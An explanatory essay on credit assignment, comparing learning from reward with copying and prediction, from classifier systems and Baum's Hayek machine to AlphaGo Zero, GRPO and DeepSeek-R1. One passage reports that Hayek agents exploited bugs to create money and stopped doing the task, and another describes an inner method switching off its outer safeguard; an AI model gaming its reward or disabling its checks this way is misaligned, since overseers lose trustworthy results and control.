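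Suppose three rules always act in the same order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength on every run, and the reward at the end is 20. On the first run, every rule pays 10. The last rule receives 20 and rises to 110, while the other two break even. On the second run, the last rule bids 11, so the middle rule gains 1. On the third run, the middle rule bids 10.1, so the first rule gains 0.1. The effect of the reward moves back one rule per run, just as the animal's prediction of food moved back to the tone. Eventually all three strengths approach 200, where each rule pays 20 and receives 20.

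In practice, classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) attributes this to unclear ownership. Many rules could be active at once and share the reward, so a rule could be rewarded for being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had made things worse.

### The Hayek machine

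Baum's answer was a program he named after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices combine knowledge no single person has. Hibbard pointed Yudkowsky to Baum's economic experiments in 2006 because they addressed credit assignment. The Hayek machine contains hundreds of agents, each a small program with some money. They take turns to own the whole world, which in this case is a puzzle:

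1. Each agent works out what its program would do to the puzzle as it now stands, and puts a value on the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
3. The new owner makes its moves and keeps any reward they bring.
4. It then sells the puzzle to the winner of the next auction.

An agent's profit from one turn is therefore:

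profit = reward + next bid − own bid

This is the formula for the reward prediction error, with a discount of 1 and bids in place of value estimates. But here the estimates improve by selection, since agents do not correct their own. An agent with a bad estimate loses money, and the system deletes it when its wealth falls below its starting capital. An agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, provides the copy's starting capital, and takes a share of the copy's profits.

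In this example, three agents act in a chain. A cleaner removes wrong blocks, a stacker puts the right ones in place, and a closer declares the puzzle finished and collects a reward of 10. Each bids the amount shown when its turn comes and very little at other times. The cleaner, which goes first, pays its bid to the outside world.

| Stage | Cleaner's bid | Stacker's bid | Closer's bid | Cleaner's profit | Stacker's profit | Closer's profit |
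|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| A rival closer bids 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A rival stacker bids 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A rival cleaner bids 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first the closer keeps most of the money, although it does the least work. Because its profit is large, a mutated copy can outbid it, and the higher price goes to the stacker. Competition between stackers then passes the money to the cleaner. An agent that knocked the stack over would have to sell the puzzle for less than it paid, and would soon go broke.

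The scheme depends on property rights and on conservation of money. The puzzle has one owner at a time, and the owner can keep it by outbidding everyone else, at no cost because it pays itself. Money is conserved if every payment one agent makes goes to another agent. The agents as a group can then get richer only by earning reward from the world. If each sale gave the seller more than the buyer paid, two agents could grow rich by selling the puzzle back and forth without moving a block.

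Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. One stack is a pattern, and the other three hold the same set of blocks, jumbled. The machine has to copy the pattern onto a particular stack and then declare itself finished. If the copy is correct, it gets a reward equal to the pattern's height, and otherwise it gets nothing. In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with patterns 200 blocks high. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, each making tens of moves, with no reward until the end. A neural network that learned value estimates solved patterns only up to about 8 blocks high, even on an easier version of the puzzle.

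The results were much worse when the researchers broke the economic rules. When they picked the winning bidder by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. When bugs let agents create money, the agents exploited the bugs and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a tax took too much money out, the economy collapsed, leaving agents that acted almost at random.

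The designers gave the machine considerable help. Its agents could call a ready-made instruction that counted how many blocks were already correct, and without it they managed patterns of about 50 blocks. Training started with one-block puzzles and moved to larger ones as the machine improved. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that needed rewards for partial progress. The designers also supplied a perfect world model, an exact simulation on which each agent could try out its moves before bidding. On Rubik's cube, the machine put about half the cube in order and then got stuck, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation.

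The Hayek machine shows that payments can carry credit along a very long chain, and it is good evidence for Hibbard's view that credit assignment is the key problem. It is weaker evidence that solving this problem would produce a general understanding of the world. The same caution applies to *Economy of Minds*, a recent revival that replaces Baum's small programs with agents that all run on one language model and differ only in their written instructions. The Kempner Institute's article *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that a group of such agents raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 15.9% to 57%. The market helped to find useful specialists, but the model had already learned language and mathematics before the auctions began.

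### Bankruptcy outside, planning inside

Firms seldom hold auctions among their own staff. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture is green, because most people work inside organisations where managers give instructions.

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this arrangement as learning on two levels. The outer level is a slow and wasteful test that nobody can cheat for long, such as bankruptcy for a firm or death for an animal. It provides very little information, because a firm may make billions of decisions before it fails, and the failure doesn't show whether the cause was the wrong accountant, too little research or a war abroad. The inner level uses faster methods, such as sales forecasts and software that plans delivery routes.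 These can compare thousands of options in an afternoon, but they optimize a stand-in for success, such as the number of daily users. If the stand-in is misleading, the firm eventually runs out of money.

In one of Branwen's examples, the inner method does learn by reward. DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. During matches, each agent learned from points for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, the system replaced agents that won less often with mutated copies of those that won more. Learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow, but agents trained only on points might have earned many of them and still lost matches.

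The two-level account does not, however, require the inner level to learn from reward. Route-planning software calculates a short route from a map, and a forecasting program learns to predict sales from past data. Neither needs a reward signal, even though the firm that uses them has to make a profit. A two-level system can therefore depend on selection at the outer level while most of the thinking happens by other means.

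The outer test works only if the inner method cannot switch it off. Branwen describes attempts to protect people who had lost their sense of pain through leprosy or diabetes. Engineers built gloves and socks that warned patients when heat or pressure became dangerous, but the patients ignored them. When the engineers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing, and turned it back on.

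Branwen also sees a serious weakness in the comparison between markets and evolution. Markets select among varied firms, but firms can't reproduce. A bacterium's offspring is nearly identical to it, while a company's new division may lack whatever made the parent successful. If firms could copy themselves accurately, descendants of the best-run company would dominate every industry by now. He concludes that bankruptcy maintains a minimum standard and perhaps brings modest improvement. He thinks that, apart from gains from new technology, the average firm is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago. The exception for technology is important because people can copy a technology much more easily than a company.

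### Why copying won

Copying poses a challenge to any theory that puts reward at the center of learning, because the copier can skip the trials. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested how well it pays with a computer tournament and a prize of €10,000. They received 104 entries, each a strategy for simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours paid well and most paid badly, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent had three options:

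- *Innovate*: learn a new behaviour at random, with its exact payoff.
- *Observe*: see a behaviour that another agent is using, with some risk of error.
- *Exploit*: use a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Only Exploit earned a payoff, so an agent earned nothing on a turn it spent on either kind of learning. Agents died at random, on average after 50 rounds, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

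The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had expected a mixture of copying and independent learning to win. When the organisers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. Copying won even though 53% of all observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, usually because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

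Copying helps because an agent playing Exploit normally uses the best behaviour it knows, so a copier benefits from comparisons the other agent has already made. If the average payoff is 1, a random new behaviour is worth 1 on average. With the kind of payoffs used in the tournament, the best of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of three about 1.83.

*Discountmachine* also took account of how old its information was:

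expected payoff = remembered payoff × chance of no change + average payoff × chance of change

Suppose a behaviour had a payoff of 20 five rounds ago, the average payoff is 4, and each payoff has a 10% chance of changing each round. The chance that the behaviour's payoff hasn't changed is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so its expected payoff is about 13.4. The agent can make this prediction about the world without having tried the behaviour.

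### When copying helps a population

Copiers still depend on someone to make the discoveries. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread without making a population better off. For example, if the right behaviour is worth 10 points and takes 4 points of effort to work out, people who learn for themselves always end up with 6. Copying takes no effort but yields nothing if the behaviour is out of date. While copiers are rare, they usually copy someone who has just worked out the right behaviour, so they might be right 90% of the time and average 9. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. They stop spreading when they are right only 60% of the time, because everyone then averages 6, the same as if nobody copied.

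The introduction to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* credits Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with a way to avoid this result. It holds when copying only saves people the effort of learning for themselves, but copying can also make their own learning easier or more accurate. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed "critical" copying, in which people copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour fails. If failure is obvious at once, a critical copier in the example would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while everyone else gets 6.

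Among the tournament's finalists, populations that did more of their learning by copying had slightly higher average payoffs. Among weak strategies, populations that copied more had much lower payoffs. But the strategies that did best in competition tended to give lower average payoffs when everyone used them. When copying errors never introduced new behaviours, populations that only copied could not keep their payoffs high.

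*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, in which agents could also spend turns improving a behaviour they knew. All agents benefited when the behaviours around them improved, but improving one was usually not worth the turns it took, because others could copy the result with a single observation. The best entries improved a behaviour only when they had a good chance of making up for the lost turns. Once behaviours were highly refined, a strategy of copying one agent once and never learning anything again could displace more complex ones.

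### Recipes that nobody understands

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success as a species mainly to this kind of inheritance, much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains enough cyanide to poison people who eat it unprocessed. Tukanoan peoples in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. The damage from the remaining cyanide might appear only years later, and she would have little reason to connect it with her cooking.

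Credit assignment is very hard here because the harm appears after a long delay and could have many other causes. A cook who learned only from her own results would probably drop the extra steps, but copying her mother exactly would keep her healthy even if she didn't know why. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

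Branwen doubts that customs are usually this wise. He points out that whole cultures rarely die out, and that when they do, it has little to do with any particular custom. He accepts that farming practices can improve, because harvests give regular feedback, but notes that most traditional medicine does not work. Henrich's case depends more on people copying healthier or more successful neighbours, which can happen within a generation, than on whole cultures dying out. Even so, faithful copying preserves mistakes as well as discoveries, as the onion in the varnish shows.

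Reward may still determine whom people copy. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, had people choose between colored squares while they could see what others had chosen. The majority's choice was usually the better one for one group and the worse one for another. When both groups then chose between two new colors, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second. People had learned from their own rewards whether to follow the majority, though this does not mean that they learned by reward what the majority knew.

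*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes another experiment, in which 1,155 participants played a game that involved moving through networks of gains and losses. The best route began with losses that led to gains of 400 points. People typically missed it because they tend to avoid early losses, but once machines had found the strategy, people could easily learn it from them and pass it on to others.

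### One discovery, many copies

Societies need trials and some measure of success to make discoveries, and copying to preserve them. Most of what any one person knows comes from copying. Someone had to invent long division and check that it gave right answers, but millions of children have since learned it from a teacher. They may get praise or good marks, but these rewards contain no instructions for dividing. If everyone had to learn only from their own rewards, a society would lose most of its knowledge within a lifetime.

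Copying is therefore the main way societies learn. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes, however, that several research groups have found that people in experiments copy less than would maximise their payoffs. Hibbard's broad sense of reinforcement describes how firms, theories and customs survive, but it explains little about how their contents pass from one person to another. The cook who inherits the manioc recipe benefits from many earlier trials without having been rewarded or poisoned in any of them. A machine that learns from human writing can benefit in the same way.

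## What learning costs with reward and without it

Copying an expert takes little computing because someone else has already run the trials. Hibbard claimed in 2006 that reinforcement learning is critical to reaching intelligence with a feasible amount of computing, but he did not say what he was comparing it with. Learning from reward could take less computing than blind search and still take far more than copying an expert.

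A simple example for the comparison is a lock that opens after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row. It has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. In the basic version, the learner finds out whether the lock has opened only after entering all 20 choices.

| Method | What the learner needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | A lock to try | About a million attempts on average |
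| Reward only when the lock opens | A lock to try | The same, until the first success |
| Reward after each choice | A light that comes on after a correct choice | At most 40 single choices |
| Learning from an example | Someone who knows the combination | One demonstration |
| A hand-written rule | An engineer who knows the combination | No attempts |
| Planning with a model | An accurate model of the mechanism | No attempts, but some computing |

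A learner that never repeated a combination would need about half a million attempts. Reward at the end doesn't help at first, because every failed attempt earns zero and there is nothing to reinforce. With the light, the learner tries left, and if the light stays off, it knows the correct choice is right. It needs at most two tries for each choice. Value estimates can replace the light, since a rise in the estimate indicates a correct choice. But the learner can't form useful estimates until it has reached the reward at least once.

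Planning helps only if the model contains the right knowledge. Someone who knows how the lock's parts fit together may be able to work out the combination, but a person who knows only that each press moves a lever left or right still has a million combinations to try.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their agent knows where every action leads and has to learn only the rewards. In the hard cases they constructed, the number of attempts it needs still grows exponentially with the number of steps, just as each extra choice on the lock doubles the number of combinations. This can happen even when a simple formula gives the best action in every situation. A learner shown the right actions can work out such a formula from a moderate number of examples.

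These are worst cases, though Du and colleagues argue that similar cases may well arise in practice. They also list conditions under which learning from reward is efficient, such as a deterministic world in which a simple formula gives the exact value of every action.

### What a success or failure reveals

Information theory measures how much a learner can find out from an attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If an attempt has a probability p of success, the average information in its result is:

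information per attempt = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The first term is for success and the second for failure. At the lock, a success would reveal the whole combination, which is 20 bits, but its chance is less than one in a million. A failure rules out only one combination, which provides about 0.0000014 bits. The average is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. One demonstration provides all 20 bits, as much as roughly a million early attempts.

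| Chance of success | Average attempts until the first success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.08 bits |

Reward is most informative when the learner succeeds about half the time, and uninformative when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The lack of information near 100% is a problem when training a machine that must almost never fail.

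Changing the kind of reward does not always help when success is rare. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a language model rewarded based on the probability it gives the correct answer learns nothing if that probability starts close to zero.

A teacher can often keep the success rate near half by starting with an easier task. Suppose a helper sets the first 19 choices correctly and leaves the last one to the learner, then sets only 18, and so on. The learner needs at most two attempts at each stage, or 40 in all, although the reward still comes only when the lock opens. The helper could just reveal the lock's combination, but a parent who can't explain how to balance on a bicycle can still help by holding the saddle. Playing against an equal opponent also keeps the success rate near half.

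### The information in prediction

In a 2016 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data (Synced, 2019). Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning, in which the data supplies the correct answers.

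The comparison depends on how much information each kind of training gives. On a slide for a later talk, LeCun (2022) put reward at "a few bits for some samples" and human labels at 10 to 10,000 bits each. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he gave the example of a label that picks one of 1,000 categories, which gives a little less than 10 bits. By the same calculation, the program that learns to read 95 printed characters gets about 6.6 bits from its first label. If its teacher told it only whether a random guess was right, it would get about 0.08 bits on average. A program that predicts the next frame of a film can check its guess against every point in the actual frame.

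Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the difference for the largest language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. These models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next gives it at most about 16 bits. A model soon learns to predict many of them, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumed GPT-4 could store about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits and was trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

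A model that learns from reward may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it gets less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt at tasks that take a person more than an hour. By these figures, prediction provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reward for the 10,000-token attempts, and 3 million times as much for the million-token ones.

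Ord warns that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in usefulness. The exact wording of a hasty online comment is of very little use to a model, but information that it has failed at its task is always useful.

A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates how quickly the returns diminish. By its estimate, developers typically need 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much when it answers questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on this. Low information per token would not by itself explain the diminishing returns. If reward were always 10,000 times less informative, every improvement would need more computing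 by the same factor, but later improvements would not need relatively more than earlier ones.

### Fewer bits, but about the right thing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, once agreed with Ord's reasoning but was puzzled by how quickly language models improve when they learn from reward. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he suggests that reward provides very little information, but all of it concerns success, while most of the far larger amount that prediction provides has nothing to do with the task.

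*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation. If a model makes four attempts at a problem and a checker marks each one right or wrong, the marks contain at most 4 bits. A worked solution contains many more, but copying it doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest, so the model has to learn them all. When the model makes many attempts of its own, the details that matter correlate with success, and the effects of the others average out. This may be why a model with only 13 adjustable parameters learned school mathematics better from reward than from worked solutions.

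Levi's varnish recipe shows the same thing. An apprentice who copies the recipe adds the onion along with everything else, but one who makes the varnish with and without it and scores the results learns that the onion makes no difference.

These explanations don't mean that reward is an efficient way to learn everything. Millidge thinks learning from reward works on language models because pretraining has already brought them close to success, so they need only a small correction. Learning a language from scratch this way would take far too many bits of information, and a larger network that learned only from reward, he argues, would still receive the same trickle. Early programs that learned video games from reward had to learn to see and to play at the same time, while a person who picks up a new game in minutes already knows how to see. Du and colleagues note that some games took these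 programs millions of samples.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the range of things a learner can do more than how well it can do any one of them. DeepMind's Go program was better than any human player but could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. When DeepMind trained programs on video games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

### Learning without a teacher

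Reward can also teach things that nobody can demonstrate. A chemist who wants a new antibiotic can't look up the right molecule, but can test whether a molecule kills bacteria. A learner that only copies is unlikely to become much better than its teachers.

AlphaGo Zero is the classic example of a program that surpassed its teachers' knowledge. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had started by learning from thousands of games between people, as DeepMind (2017) explains. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned entirely from games against itself:

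1. In each position, it explored possible continuations with 1,600 simulations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win.
2. It chose a move according to how much the search favoured it.
3. At the end of the game, the winner received +1 and the loser −1.
4. It then adjusted the network to predict both the winner and the moves that the search had favoured.

The better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

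In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network predicted human moves more accurately and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

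AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about "ladders", long sequences of forced moves that end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. It also needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played more than 25 times as many.

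The results of 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits. AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game because its search gave it a detailed set of preferred moves to copy in every position. The search used computing power to turn the rules and the network's estimates into better examples, without adding new facts about Go. Search also accounts for much of the final program's strength. In a later, longer run, the program's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

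AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a program can exceed human experts without copying them, but it had more than wins and losses to learn from. It also had the exact rules, a clear measure of success, and 4.9 million practice games that needed only computing time. Surgeons can't get nearly that much practice because they need real patients.

### Checking and producing

It is easy to check who has won a game of Go but very hard to play well. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this kind of gap between checking and doing explains why reward can help even when it adds no information.

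Swamy and colleagues studied programs that learn to summarise text from people's choices between pairs of summaries. The direct method adjusts a language model to make the preferred summaries more likely than the rejected ones. The indirect method first uses the same choices to train a reward model, a program that scores summaries. The language model then writes its own summaries and learns from their scores. These new summaries add no information about what people like, because no person judges them. Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions both methods give the same result.

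In their experiments, however, the indirect method did better, even with the same data, starting model and update rule. Its win rate in comparisons was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this lead stayed about the same when the researchers used only part of the data.

A maze shows how this could happen. To check a route, a program has to learn only that the route must not go through walls and must end at the exit. To find the way from anywhere in the maze, it has to learn the right direction at every point, which takes many more examples. A program that learns the simple check first can then use computing power to find a route that passes.

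If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, the summaries were only two words long, and the indirect method gained about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score depended on how closely a summary matched the wording of one written by a person, and the indirect method gained nothing. Checking that match requires the person's summary, and a program that has it can simply copy it out.

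The researchers did not rule out every other explanation, and they expect the advantage to disappear if there are enough human choices to learn from. Their result supports the use of reward, but for a somewhat different reason than Hibbard gave. He said that reinforcement saves computing, but here it uses more computing to make better use of limited data. The model wrote 25 summaries of each text so that the reward model could pick out the best and the worst.

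Swamy and colleagues also note that, in theory, a program could calculate the best policy from the reward model without trial and error. The benefit comes from having a good check and searching for a policy that passes it. Reinforcement learning is a convenient way to search, but a planner with a utility function might also work.

### Choosing what to learn from

A learner that acts for itself can also correct its own mistakes. Someone who learns to drive only by watching a good driver will rarely see the car drift towards the edge of the road, so they may not know how to steer back. A learner that drifts and gets a bad score can find out how to recover.

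This advantage comes from the learner's own experience and does not require reward. When a student driver's car drifts, an instructor in the passenger seat can say "steer left," which gives the student the right answer when it is needed. In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues described a training method that works this way. The program acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the program reaches, and the program learns from these corrections.

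Choosing what to test can save even more. A researcher knows that a metal melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find its melting point to within one degree. She heats a sample to 500 degrees. If it stays solid, she tries 750, and if it melts, she tries 250. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about 0.98 degrees (1,000 ÷ 2<sup>10</sup>). If she picked temperatures at random, she would need about two thousand tests. Only the nearest result on each side of the melting point would matter, and after a thousand tests those two would still be about two degrees apart on average.

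The researcher needs only a measure of her uncertainty to choose her tests well. She picks the temperature at which melting and staying solid seem equally likely, so each test gives her one full bit of information. She doesn't have to learn from reward which tests are useful. Hibbard could call the reduction in uncertainty a reinforcement value, as he did with predictive accuracy, but the researcher would still calculate the next temperature.

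A learner that freely chooses what to try can still learn slowly, because its speed also depends on which questions it can get answered. The learner at the lock chooses every combination it tries, but none is more likely to work than the others. If it could ask whether the first choice is left, and so on for each later choice, it would need only 20 questions.

### When reward is worth the cost

Prediction and reward can each make up for the other's weakness. A learner that gets each of the 20 choices right half the time opens the lock about once in a million attempts. If it learns enough from examples to get each choice right 80% of the time, it opens the lock about once in 87 attempts. That is often enough for it to learn from reward, and if practice raises its accuracy on each choice to 97%, it opens the lock more than half the time.

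A participant in the online discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* uses the same arithmetic to argue that reinforcement could give a model abilities it practically lacked before. Another replies that the gains will soon stop if reward only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do. Both could be right about the lock, since practice can't raise the success rate of a step above 100%.

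Hibbard's efficiency claim holds best for tasks in which people can recognise success but can't show how to achieve it, and in which the learner succeeds fairly often and practice takes few resources. It fails when success is very rare, or when good examples are available and attempts take many resources. It also fails for most learning about what the world is like, because every observation can correct a prediction, while rewards are few. If someone knows the rules for a task, writing them by hand takes fewer resources than any learning, but nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face.

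In his June 2006 message, Hibbard chose reinforcement for a task that may be harder to learn that way. He gave up his earlier idea of using supervised learning to permanently set how a super-intelligent machine recognises people and their emotions. He wanted the machine to keep learning this by reinforcement, partly because people might one day change their physical form. But supervised learning can also continue for as long as someone supplies new examples. A machine that had to learn what a frown means from people's happiness a year later would face a hard credit-assignment problem, while a labelled picture would give it the answer immediately.

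The claim was more plausible in 2006, when the main practical alternatives were hand-written rules and fairly small collections of labelled examples. A program can now learn language and facts from a large part of what people have written, so it no longer needs reward to teach it these before it can succeed at anything.

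## What language models gain from prediction and from reward

Language models are the largest test so far of how much a machine can learn without reward in the narrow sense. Developers train them in stages and usually introduce reward only after the model has learned to predict text. Researchers can therefore estimate what reward added by comparing a model before and after the later stages.

### The stages of training

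| Stage | What the model learns from | Is there a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of text, in which it predicts each next token | No |
| Demonstrations | Example questions with good replies, which it learns to predict | No |
| Preferences | Scores for its own replies, from a program that has learned what people prefer | Yes |
| Checked outcomes | Scores for its own answers, from a program that tests whether they are right | Yes |

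Some developers skip or repeat a training stage. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Training on demonstrations teaches it to reply to the question instead.

The last two stages both use reward but are difficult for different reasons. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main difficulty with preferences is working out what people like from inconsistent choices. When outcomes are checked, the score is reliable, but the model has to find rare right answers among a huge number of possible ones. Checking works only where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so developers still need preferences for tasks such as writing. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement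 Learning* (2026) calls training on checked outcomes the dominant method for the later training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Learning from checked answers

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checking program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
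3. The algorithm computes the group's average score and compares each answer with it.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable.
5. It limits the size of each adjustment, usually with a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

The strength of the push on each answer is:

push = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

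The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary. The push depends on how many of the answers were right, as this example with 16 answers shows:

| Right answers out of 16 | Push on each right answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attempt, but the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. The group's average reward serves as a value estimate, since it predicts how well the model will do on that question. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model, to make this estimate.

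### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this method. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model on checked outcomes without any demonstrations. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format.

The researchers tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. With one attempt per problem, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it wrote 16 answers and submitted the most common one, it scored 86.7%.

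Nobody had shown the model how to reason in this training, yet it began to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches. It suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Part of the improvement came from having more room to write. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in training, scores and answer lengths both jumped.

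Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which contained about 8 million times as much information if Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token is right.

Guo and colleagues give pretraining much of the credit. R1-Zero skipped the demonstration stage, but its base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reward to select from. Some of the web pages in the training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

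R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the same base model and alternated demonstrations with reward:

| Stage of DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 score, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% |
| After thousands of demonstrations | 59.0% |
| After reward for checked answers | 74.0% |
| After more demonstrations, including other kinds of task | 78.1% |
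| After reward for checked answers and for preferences | 79.8% |

Here the largest gain came from demonstrations. Reward may still have been necessary, because someone has to produce good demonstrations. Guo and colleagues say they used reasoning from R1-Zero to train other models, so some of what R1 copied may have come from reward.

### One attempt and many

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then:

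chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After training, the model has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 |
| 4 | 34 | 60 |
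| 8 | 57 | 60 |
| 16 | 81 | 60 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 60 |

The figures are averages. The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts. Training has made the model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, using problems in mathematics, programming and the interpretation of images. The trained versions always solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals always solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained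 version when both had 128 attempts.

The gap grew during training. In one run, the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. A model that concentrates on its most successful approach stops trying rarer ones, which are sometimes the only ones that work.

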